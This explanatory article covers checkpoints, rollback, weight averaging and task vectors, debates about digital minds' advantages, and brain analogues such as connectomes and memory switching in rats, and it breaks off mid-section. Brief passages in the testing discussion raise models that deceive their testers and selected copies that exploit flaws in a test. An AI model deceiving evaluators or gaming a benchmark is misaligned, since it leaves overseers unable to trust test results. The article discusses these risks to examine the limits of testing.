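# Whole-model operations on neural networks: checkpoints, rollback, merging and task vectors

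## Weights, checkpoints and the four operations

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure sets these numbers, not a programmer. Because the weights hold what the network has learned, an engineer can save them to a file, load them later, copy them, average them with another list of the same length, or add and subtract the differences between lists. These are whole-model operations, meaning that they apply one simple rule to all the weights at once, without regard to what particular weights do. Little like this is possible with brains. The arithmetic is easy, but how much it helps the people who build and oversee neural networks is less clear.

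### Weights and training

A neural network passes numbers forward through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result on. A weight is the strength of one connection, a definition also used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The arrangement of layers and units is the architecture. For a given architecture, the weights determine how the network responds to any input. The usual symbol for the full list of weights is θ (theta).

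Training normally starts from random weights and lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error. A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the piece of text that comes next. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, without anyone deciding what a particular weight should represent.

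Developers train large models in stages. Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. In this stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports on six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, the largest of which was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower data or goals, such as radiology images or computer programming. The model it starts from is called the base model, which may already have had more training after pre-training. For example, the specialised versions of the largest K2-Horizon model start from weights trained on about 1.9 trillion further tokens.

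Fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot while barely moving the weights. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned a model of 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on their general test items rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, while the weights, treated as one vector, moved by 0.44% of that vector's length.

Distillation also transfers skills between models, by training one model to imitate another's outputs. Like other training, it requires data and compute. Because it doesn't copy or edit the imitated model's weights, the two models can have quite different architectures.

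### Checkpoints, and why the same file is the same model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. It often includes the other data needed to resume training, such as running averages of recent adjustments to the weights. Developers save checkpoints frequently. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI saves one at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 for a single model. The K2 Team released 380 across its six models. The largest of the six has 379 billion weights, and its final file takes up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight.

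*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what is needed to run a model besides its weights: the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into numbered pieces), a full account of the architecture, and code that runs the model on any input. Two machines with the same copies of all of these, including the weights, have the same model. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so they stay the same however many questions the model answers, unless someone trains it again.

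The same model can still give different answers to the same question. One cause is deliberate. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. But answers can vary even when engineers turn random selection off, and the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of this remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A busy server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and the texts diverge from that point. With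 random selection off, a server given exactly the same set of requests repeats its output exactly.

Different chips also add numbers in different orders. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on one mathematics test varied by up to 9% across twelve hardware and software set-ups, with the weights held fixed. A difference that large could mislead someone comparing two versions of a model on two different machines. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in a network's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, and got results identical to the last bit on three generations of NVIDIA chip. The same file therefore gives the same model in the sense that the weights define the same function, but the wording of its answers may still vary.

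### Four things to do with a list of numbers

Restoring a model, which engineers also call rollback, means replacing its current weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. Copying a model means duplicating the file. A copy becomes a branch when someone trains or uses it separately from the original. The checkpoint that two branches start from is their common ancestor.

Averaging takes two or more models and computes, position by position, the mean of their weights:

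θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

Averaging weights is the simplest form of merging, which means combining the weights of several models into one model of the same size. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the original models. Averaging combines the weights at the same position in each model, so the models need the same architecture. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) adds that it is just as important in practice for the models to have been trained from the same earlier model, because networks trained from separate random starts can do the same job with their units in different positions.

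The fourth operation works with differences between models. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as what fine-tuning did to the weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Anyone who has τ can apply it, in any amount, to a model of the same architecture:

θ_new = θ + λτ

The number λ (lambda) is the scaling coefficient. If θ is the base model, λ = 0 leaves it unchanged and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ subtracts the task vector to try to remove what fine-tuning added. To combine several skills, one adds their task vectors, with either a separate λ for each or the same λ for all.

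The K2 Team used all four operations in making the K2-Horizon models. Each stage of training begins by loading the checkpoint from the previous stage. For five of the six models, the team averaged the last few pre-training checkpoints before continuing. The team then branched the largest model into five specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged them back into one model. The merge took a few minutes of the 13.3-day final phase of training. For the smallest model, the team merged two specialists by adding task vectors.

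Software developers have long kept old versions of their code, split off branches and merged them again. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), describes Git-Theta, a tool that does the same for weights. In this analogy, a task vector is a "diff", the record of what changed between two versions. The analogy doesn't hold for merging. When two programmers have changed the same line, version-control software normally stops so that a person can choose which change to keep. Two numbers can always be added or averaged, so a merge of weights goes through whether or not the result is any good.

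### A model with two weights

Take a base model with only two weights, (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning on one task produces model A, with weights (1.4, 2.0). Fine-tuning the same base on another task produces model B, with weights (1.0, 1.5).

| | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector of A | (1.4, 2.0) − (1.0, 2.0) | (0.4, 0.0) |
| Task vector of B | (1.0, 1.5) − (1.0, 2.0) | (0.0, −0.5) |
| Average of A and B | half of (2.4, 3.5) | (1.2, 1.75) |
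| Base plus both task vectors | (1.0, 2.0) + (0.4, 0.0) + (0.0, −0.5) | (1.4, 1.5) |
| Base minus A's task vector | (1.0, 2.0) − (0.4, 0.0) | (0.6, 2.0) |

Averaging turns out to be a special case of adding. Half of A's task vector is (0.2, 0.0) and half of B's is (0.0, −0.25). Add both halves to the base and the result is (1.2, 1.75), which is the average. The same holds for models of any size:

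θ_base + ½(θ_A − θ_base) + ½(θ_B − θ_base) = ½θ_A + ½θ_B

Khan and colleagues note that, with k models, λ = 1/k gives the mean and λ = 1 gives the full sum. The base drops out of the equation only when the coefficients add up to 1. So a person can average two models without the base, but needs the base's weights to add the changes at full strength or to subtract a change.

In this example A changed only the first weight and B only the second, so the full sum keeps both changes. In real fine-tuning, the changes overlap. Khan and colleagues compared pairs of specialised models with a more general fine-tune of the same base, and found that both models in a pair differed from the general one in about 340 million of the 421 million positions.

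The table also doesn't show the models' outputs. Suppose the tiny network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. For an input of 1, the base outputs 2.0, A outputs 2.8 and B outputs 1.5, so A's fine-tuning raised the output by 0.8 and B's lowered it by 0.5. Adding both weight changes to the base gives an output of 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1, whereas adding both output changes to the base's output would give 2.3. The output changes don't add up the way the weight changes do because the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of the other, and a large network contains billions of such dependencies.

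One standard way to measure this problem is to compute the loss at points on the straight line between the two models, (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1. The average is at α = ½. Song and Zheng define the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the loss of the worse endpoint. If there is no barrier, the average does at least as well as the worse endpoint.

### Coarse, and reliable or not

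All four operations are coarse, meaning that the person who performs them does not know what a given weight does. Some merging recipes treat weights unequally, for instance by discarding the smallest entries of each task vector, but they are still coarse because the file shows the size of a change and not its function. The alternative is for a researcher to find out what some part of the network does and change it for that reason. The science needed for such edits is still young. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", which is much of the reason that operations that don't require this understanding are attractive.

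A coarse operation is reliable if it has the intended effect, its side effects stay small, and someone can predict the result before trying it.

Edits need to be tested for both their intended effect and their side effects, because either test is easy to pass alone. Setting every weight to zero removes any unwanted behavior, along with everything else the model can do, and leaving the model unchanged causes no side effects. Ilharco and colleagues therefore scored each edited model on both the target tasks they meant to change and control tasks on which performance should stay the same. However, control tasks detect only the kinds of damage that researchers thought to test for.

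Predicting the results of these operations is harder. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by measuring how models performed on held-out examples. This is sensible when a trial takes minutes, but it finds a good setting by search rather than by prediction. Song and Zheng list predicting whether a given set of models will merge well as an open problem. Khan and colleagues tested published explanations of merging directly by deriving ten numerical predictions from them and recording these before running new experiments. One prediction held, one held in part, seven failed, and one could not be tested. They used a single small model and synthetic data, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

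Restoring and copying have a large advantage because they produce a network that has existed before. What its developers learned about it still applies, as long as the software and data around it have not changed. Averaging networks, or adding a task vector to a base network or subtracting one from it, usually produces a network that nobody has run.

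## Three views of what these operations are worth

The debate about what these operations are worth is older than today's large language models. Much of it concerns brain emulation, a hypothetical program, made by scanning a particular brain in detail, that would reproduce the brain's working closely enough to do that person's job. Much like the owner of a neural network, the owner of an emulation could run, save and copy it while having little idea how it thinks.

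Some writers expect an owner who doesn't understand how a mind works to gain a great deal anyway, by saving good states, copying them and trying out changes more or less blindly. Others agree that saving and copying would be valuable, but doubt that the owner could improve or combine minds without that understanding. A third view, from interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), is a worry that coarse operations are good enough for daily engineering but give no grounds for confidence about what a model will do in a new situation.

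### A large advantage without understanding

People work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all while asleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that the owner of an emulation could avoid most of this by saving its state regularly and finding the save from which it works best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that save, let it do the task, and then delete it to free the computer for the next copy.

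For a longer job, the copy first learns what it needs to know, and the owner then saves it again. Fresh copies of the new save start with that knowledge, and each can do part of the job. Shulman thought this routine might multiply output severalfold on tasks under about an hour.

Shulman treated that as a one-off gain, and expected more from experiments that build on one another. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, start the next round from the best performers and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the program to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but the owner would keep the few that helped, without needing to know why they did.

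The number of rounds matters more than the size of each batch. If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies scores on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Testing 1,000 times as many copies therefore increases the gain by only about half. Starting each new round from the previous winner can keep improving the model, as long as useful changes remain and the test measures what the owner cares about.

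All this requires workers who accept deletion, and Shulman mainly examined how groups of such workers might arise. He called these groups superorganisms, meaning sets of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some people might accept deletion because they think a person survives as long as a sufficiently similar copy does. Others might accept it for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

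Shulman applied the same method to trust. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so the owner can test one save exhaustively, including in staged situations, and then run any number of copies. Experience might gradually change a copy's values, so the owner replaces each copy with a fresh one before that happens. Restoring a copy to a saved state can also make it forget what it has seen since. Shulman imagined rival countries letting in each other's emulated inspectors to look for forbidden weapons. If the inspectors were regularly restored, they could report a violation without bringing home everything else they had seen.

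Nearly all of this depends on measuring behaviour. The exception is his suggestion that the owner might learn about a copy's loyalties by observing its software directly, which would require some knowledge of how the software represents loyalty.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the argument from emulations to any mind that runs on a computer. He described two ways such a mind could improve itself. The first was to understand its own architecture well enough to work out which changes were sensible. Engineers might design an AI to make this easier, but it would be harder for emulations, particularly if neuroscience were still incomplete. The second, available to both kinds of mind, was to make thousands or millions of copies of itself and test a different change on each. Because some changes could do harm that appears only later,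 Sotala proposed testing the copies intensively over an extended period. The mind would then delete copies in which the change had been harmful or had no effect.

Copying also lowers the cost of producing a skilled worker. By the figures Sotala cited, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and most people take two or three decades to begin productive work. A copy of a trained digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala added that minds might also share individual skills by exchanging self-contained modules, so that once one mind had mastered something, the others could have it too. He noted that this would work only if skills can be separated into modules.

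The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed advantages of digital minds over biological ones in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Three of them involve whole-model operations or something close to them. The first is editability, since it would be easy to add neurons to one area of an emulated brain, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happens. The second is duplicability, meaning that a digital mind can fill all the available hardware with accurate copies, whereas a human child starts out helpless and knows nothing of what its parents learned. The third is memory sharing. A billion copies of an AI program could synchronise every hour, after which each would know whatever any of them had learned in that hour.

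Bostrom's claim about editability is only that experiments on software are easier than experiments on living tissue, which is true even if nearly all the software experiments fail. But memory sharing is useful only if it works, and Bostrom's passage doesn't explain how a program would combine a billion sets of new memories.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, compared two ways to build a computer that learns. One is digital. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precisely made parts, but different machines can run exactly the same model. Hinton calls such a model immortal because what it has learned doesn't depend on any one machine.

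The other way is to let the learning process exploit the quirks of one particular piece of analog hardware, as biology does. In such hardware, physical quantities such as voltages represent numbers directly, which could use very little power. But the knowledge would be mortal, because it would work only on that machine and be lost with it. An old machine could pass its knowledge on only through distillation, in which a younger machine learns to imitate its outputs. Education of this kind, which Hinton describes as slow and painful, is the only kind people have.

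Digital copies can do something much faster. Start N copies of a model with weights θ and show each copy different data. Copy number i works out a change to its weights, Δᵢ, that would absorb what it has seen. All the copies then adopt the average change:

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

This amounts to averaging the copies' weights. The copies are then identical again and can repeat the process. Developers spread one training run over many chips in roughly the same way.

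In a 2026 podcast interview, which CEOInterviews quotes in *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that if the copies have a trillion connections, they exchange something like a trillion bits. In other talks he has put the information in a typical sentence at about 100 bits. On those figures, one exchange is equivalent to ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to speak at one every five seconds without a break.

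These figures measure how much data the copies send, not how much they learn. A single sentence can tell the listener a very important fact, and many of a trillion small adjustments may be redundant. Each copy's change also counts for only 1/N of the average, so averaging greatly weakens a lesson that only one copy has learned. Hinton claims a smaller advantage in results than the ratio of bits would suggest. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, says that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people and that large chatbots have thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

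At an October 2023 panel on research into intelligence, Hinton said he had believed for 50 years that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better. The panel was recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT. He said that in spring 2023 he had begun to suspect that digital networks were a better form of intelligence, one that needs too much energy for evolution to have produced it.

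His argument covers copies that start out identical and come back together often. Its implications are less clear for copies that have spent a long time on different work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes those copies could combine what they know too. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel imagines companies in which AIs do every job. He thinks people who picture one very clever assistant are missing the advantages AIs would have as a group.

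Patel puts copying first. He argues that a company with one excellent AI engineer can have a million, as long as it has enough computing power. Because the cost of training is spread over all the copies, the company can justify giving each a deeper education than any person could afford. It can also copy a whole team that works well together. In his example for managers, copies of a single AI chief executive would replace some 30,000 middle managers at Google. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and the central AI would absorb what they had all learned.

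Patel then applies selection to entire firms. He borrows a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why companies that are much better than others don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy, so an excellent company can't reproduce what makes it excellent. A firm made of software could, but Patel thinks it would still need an outside measure of success, such as profit and loss, because a firm that judged itself only by its own plans could lose touch with the market.

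Patel gives his essay a 25% chance of roughly describing how such firms will work. His forecast also depends on more than coarse operations such as averaging. He expects the central AI to use written summaries, shared internal representations and precise weight edits that insert particular insights. Writing a summary isn't an operation on weights, and inserting a particular insight would be an edit based on understanding. If nobody learned to make such edits, the firm he describes would still have its million engineers, but it would find it harder to combine what they had learned.

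### A real but narrow advantage

The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of this. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumed that brain emulations, or "ems", become cheap, and used standard economics and other established science to work out what would follow. His ems can afford to save an archive copy at least once every five minutes of their own experience, which may run much faster or slower than a person's. Employers train one em and then make many copies, which spreads the cost of training.

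Short-lived copies do most of the labor in Hanson's scenario, as in Shulman's. Hanson calls these copies spurs. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by its close. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, close to Shulman's "severalfold". However, an employer who uses spurs gives up the chance for workers to learn from their tasks.

Few kinds of operation provide this advantage, but its effects are enormous. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines. That growth wouldn't require anyone to improve a mind or combine two of them.

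Hanson disagrees with Shulman mainly about how much emulations could be improved. He thinks complex brains would still be poorly understood when the first emulations ran, so nobody could usefully reorganise them "beyond a limited set of tweaks". That set could still be fairly large, and one of his wage forecasts supposes that 1,000 useful tweaks are available. But he doesn't expect the tweaks to lead to a redesigned mind. Interactions between weights complicate changes even to a network with only two weights, and a brain has vastly more interdependent parts.

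Blind trials might get around this, since a person who tests a million changes doesn't have to predict what any of them will do. Their success depends on how common useful changes are, and on whether two changes that help separately also help together. Shulman's programme requires improvements to accumulate over many rounds. If Hanson is right, the early rounds will use up the available tweaks and the later ones will yield little.

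Hanson also expects ems to become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, until after a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ems and have to retire. An employer could restore the flexibility by going back to an early save, but that save would lack the experience gained since.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered Shulman's proposal to keep values from drifting by deleting copies after a short time and starting again from the same save. He objected that such a system might innovate much less. Suppose one copy spends a year on tax law and another spends it on patents. Each adapts to its subject, and there may be no easy way to combine both adaptations in one mind. The owner can keep both copies, which will continue to diverge, or insist on a single central version, which will probably be the one that does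 best on average and may be much worse at tax than the tax specialist.

The owner must choose between resetting copies often, which discards what they learn, and letting them learn, which produces minds that can't be recombined. A reliable way to merge them would remove the need to choose. Hinton's method works for copies that pool their changes before they drift apart, but it doesn't cover copies that have learned separately for a year.

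Hanson's reply contains a second objection that applies to neural networks. Shulman's plan assumes that copies can share values with little effort, but Hanson saw no guarantee that a large mind's values are separate from the rest of it. As parts of a system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting those changes could take considerable resources. He also warned about side effects. Evolution and culture have long adapted human minds to life in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, perhaps mental agility.

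Hanson conceded to Shulman that when copies of one intensively trained em do a whole range of jobs, those workers will find it somewhat easier to agree. But he saw no reason to expect this to spread to a whole civilisation, particularly when property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate.

Some writers who expect a large advantage attached similar conditions to it. Bostrom's passage on AI Impacts restricts direct memory transfer to minds that store knowledge in a standard format, and rules it out for the first generation of brain emulations. For example, emulations of two different people may both know how to play chess, but no neuron in one brain has a known counterpart in the other, so a program would have no basis for choosing where to put the copied skill.

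Neural networks trained from separate random starts have a related problem, while models with a common ancestor at least start with a shared format. But Hanson's tax and patent specialists also have a common ancestor, and he worries that a year of separate adaptation could be enough to make them hard to merge.

Sotala's own condition was broader. He wrote that copying and the hardware advantages depend on the available hardware, while nearly all the other advantages on his list, including the transfer of skills, depend to some degree on minds being easy to understand and modify. He cited Richard Loosemore's suggestion that there may be no simple relation between what the small parts of a mind do and how the whole behaves. If so, nobody could derive an improvement from theory. Progress would be slower, but it could continue because a mind could still explore related designs systematically.

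Sotala is therefore closer to Hanson than his long list suggests. Both regard copying as nearly certain to be useful once digital minds exist. They differ in how much they expect from searching without understanding, and neither had experiments on digital minds to draw on.

### Good enough for engineering, but not for confidence

People often put a discovery to use long before they understand it. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, who chaired the CBMM panel in 2023, gave the battery as an example. When Alessandro Volta invented it, nobody understood what electricity was, yet within decades people had built electric motors, generators and telegraph lines. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism came much later and led to further advances.

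Poggio told the story as an argument for theory, but it also shows how far people can get without it. Someone who thinks of neural networks this way can be content with coarse operations. If a training run goes wrong, engineers go back to a checkpoint, and if a merged model scores well, they use it. The concern is what they can justifiably conclude from the fact that these operations work.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put this concern to the same panel, arguing that researchers badly lacked an understanding of the systems they were building and urgently needed it as the systems became more powerful. One difficulty is that AI is an engineering science, in which someone has to build a system before anyone can study it, and by then others are building the next one. He named Chris Olah's work at the AI company Anthropic, which analyses the representations inside models,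 as some of the best of its kind, and called for about a hundred times more. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote an essay on the urgency of interpretability in 2025.

Hassabis's argument is about what anyone can know about a model, however it got its weights. He wasn't discussing checkpoints or merging, but his argument is relevant to coarse operations because the people who use them judge the results almost entirely by tests.

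The panel raised several problems with such tests. Hassabis wanted to know whether models could deceive, and pointed out that researchers would first have to define deception in a way they could test rigorously. A model that can deceive people might also deceive its testers, so a good score on a test for deception is weaker evidence than a good score on a spelling test.

Models also have uneven abilities. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than the world champion, yet Hassabis noted that people could make it play strangely by leading it into unusual positions. A human expert's success at hard tasks is a good sign of competence at easier ones, but Hassabis called AI systems "lumpy" because their training can leave big holes in their knowledge. Testers will miss a hole if they don't think to look for it in the right place.

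Even a correct answer can be hard to interpret. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a chatbot that solves a difficult mathematics problem. It may have reasoned its way to the answer, or its training text may have contained something similar. The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two lead to different predictions about how the chatbot will do on the next problem.

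David Siegel, who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, added that people tune their models to whatever benchmark they have chosen, so a wrong benchmark gives them models that are good at the wrong things. This is a serious problem for Shulman's programme, because someone who keeps the copy that scores best out of a million may be keeping one that exploits a flaw in the test. The more copies there are, the more likely it is that one has found such a flaw.

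The argument is stronger for some whole-model operations than for others. A restored checkpoint has a known record, but it still has any fault that the tests missed. A merged network starts with no record of its own. After a task vector is subtracted, an unwanted behaviour may no longer appear in tests but remain possible in situations that nobody tried. A researcher who knew which part of the network produced the behaviour could check whether that part was gone.

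A good reply is that doctors prescribe some medicines without fully knowing how they work, because careful trials have shown their effects, and that neural networks should not be held to a higher standard. One answer is that a trial supports a prescription only to the extent that later patients resemble those in the trial. A general-purpose model receives requests its testers never imagined, including some from people trying to make it misbehave. This answer is weaker for a model with one narrow job, because engineers can test it on much the same inputs it will receive in use.

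The panellists didn't treat looking inside models as a replacement for testing. When an audience member raised psychophysics, the study of perception through carefully controlled behavioural experiments, Hassabis agreed that it was just what the field needed and said researchers should probably push it harder than the equivalent of recording from neurons. Sutskever doubted that such complex networks would ever have a theory as precise as those of physics, but he was sure that looser theory would remain useful. If he is right, understanding will come in degrees, and a partial account of a model's internals may or may not be better evidence than thorough testing.

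The case for interpretability rests on two claims. The first is that tests alone leave too much unknown, and the panel gave good reasons to believe this. The second is that researchers can learn enough about the inside of a model to fill the gap. The limits of testing don't establish the second claim, since both methods could fall short.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to questions that experiments can address:

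1. Is the contrast with brains as sharp as Hinton makes it, or can researchers restore, transfer or combine some of what a living brain has learned?
2. When a model develops a fault, does going back to an earlier checkpoint get rid of the cause, or only of its latest effects?
3. Can developers improve models by testing many copies and keeping the best, and can the copies pool what they learn as fully as Hinton and Bostrom expect?
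4. How far can models with a common ancestor drift apart before averaging them stops working, and what does a successful average gain?
5. Does adding task vectors produce a model with several specialists' skills, or the mediocre generalist that Hanson predicted?
6. Does subtracting a task vector remove a behaviour at little cost to the rest of the model, or does the change do damage elsewhere, as Hanson expected of attempts to increase loyalty?
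7. Do edits based on understanding have more predictable results and fewer side effects than coarse ones, as they must if interpretability is to provide the missing confidence?

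## Do brains allow anything similar?

Hinton contrasted digital networks, whose copies can share their weights, with brains, which take most of what they have learned with them when they die. But neuroscientists can map a small brain in detail and switch off certain memories in animals, and doctors can adjust a human brain with drugs or electricity. The closest thing a brain has to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell (neuron) passes signals to another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with hundreds to thousands of synapses, according to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017). Treating a brain as engineers treat a network would require reading those synaptic strengths and setting them to new values.

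### Saving and copying

The nearest thing to a saved copy of a brain is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Making one destroys the brain, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. After the animal's death, researchers preserve its brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick. They image every slice, usually with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

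The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a connectome as a matrix A, in which A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Some versions also mark whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The matrix leaves out the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives and the electrical properties of each neuron. The images used to map the connections give some hints about strength, since larger synapses tend to be stronger, but they show little of the molecules that determine how a synapse behaves. In neural-network terms, a connectome describes the architecture in detail but gives only rough estimates of the weights.

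By late 2026, researchers had complete maps of the fruit fly's central nervous system. A 2024 map of a female fly's brain covered about 140,000 neurons, and Mineault estimates that the manual correction for its first version took 33 person-years. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It has more than 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*) and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). The nerve cord matters because the brain alone does not control an animal. Another team mapped a fly's nervous system earlier in 2026 and found that local circuits control many behaviours from within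 the body parts involved (Scientific Frontline, *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped*, 2026).

Mapping a brain's wiring is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost about $7 billion to map, and a human brain almost $9 trillion.

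To get behaviour from a map, researchers have to supply what it lacks. Mineault describes a 2024 fly model by Shiu and colleagues in which each neuron adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing, and the strength of each connection is simply

w_ij = c × A_ij

where A_ij is negative for inhibitory connections. Shiu's team found the single constant c by trial and error. Even so, when they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube.

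Such a crude method works partly because fly brains are very alike and their wiring explains much of what they do. Mineault contrasts them with the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger part. A model that feeds or walks could come from almost any fly's map, so the fly results are weaker evidence that anyone can save what an individual has learned. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model has no rules for changing its synapses, so it can't form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out. Mineault examined the fly simulations posted online that September, including one that played a video game, and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

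A better test would be to teach a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain and see whether the simulated fly also avoids the smell. Checking a complete copy against its original would be even harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record each signal from nearly every neuron in any animal's brain, and that researchers rarely have both a map and recordings from the same individual.

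*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of a report, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation, which Hanson's scenario requires, a few decades away. Even a human emulation would only be a copy on a computer. Nobody could load it back into the original brain, so a living person would still have no checkpoint to return to.

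### Switching off a memory

Experimenters can change synapses in a living animal without first mapping its brain. Nabavi, Fox and colleagues did this in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP* (2014) to switch a fear memory in rats off and on. Long-term depression (LTD) and long-term potentiation (LTP) are lasting decreases and increases in the strength of synapses.

The team injected a virus into brain areas that process sound, which made neurons there sensitive to light. Three to four weeks later, they implanted an optical fibre above the amygdala, a region essential for this kind of fear learning, so that flashes of blue light would activate the inputs from those areas. They also trained the rats to press a lever for a reward. Frightened rats press less, so the pressing gave a measure of fear. The team then paired the light with a foot shock ten times, after which the light alone made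 the rats press less.

To weaken the synapses, the team gave 900 light pulses at one per second. To strengthen them, they gave five bursts of 100 pulses at 100 per second, three minutes apart. The same 12 rats went through weakening, strengthening, and then a second round of both, with a test a day after each treatment. Weakening removed the fear both times, and strengthening brought it back both times. The changes in the synapses were modest. In separate recordings from anaesthetised rats, the weakening treatment reduced the response to 82% of its starting level on average, and the strengthening treatment raised it to 118%.

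To check whether strengthening alone would make rats afraid of the light, the team gave it to nine rats that had not yet learned to connect light with shock. They showed no fear. The treatment worked on the same rats only after they had received the paired shocks, so something of the memory must have survived the weakening. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that the pairing causes further changes that strengthening alone can't produce. The experiment is therefore more like changing a scaling coefficient than restoring a checkpoint, because the experimenters turned one pathway down and up but had no saved copy of the memory to put back.

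The effect can be lasting and fairly specific. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports that the weakening treatment reduced mice's fear of a tone for up to 14 days without reducing their fear of the place where they had been shocked.

A fear can also disappear from an animal's behaviour while its trace remains in the brain. If a signal is repeated without the shock that used to follow it, the animal normally stops reacting, which psychologists call extinction. *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells* reports that, after three days of extinction, shining light on the neurons that had been active during the original learning made mice freeze again.

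### Erasing a learned movement

In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues erased a skill in mice. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, small bumps on a neuron's branches that grow as the synapse strengthens. The team designed a protein that collects in spines that have recently grown or appeared and shrinks them under blue light. They put the gene for this protein into the mice's motor cortex, then trained the animals to stay on a rotating rod.

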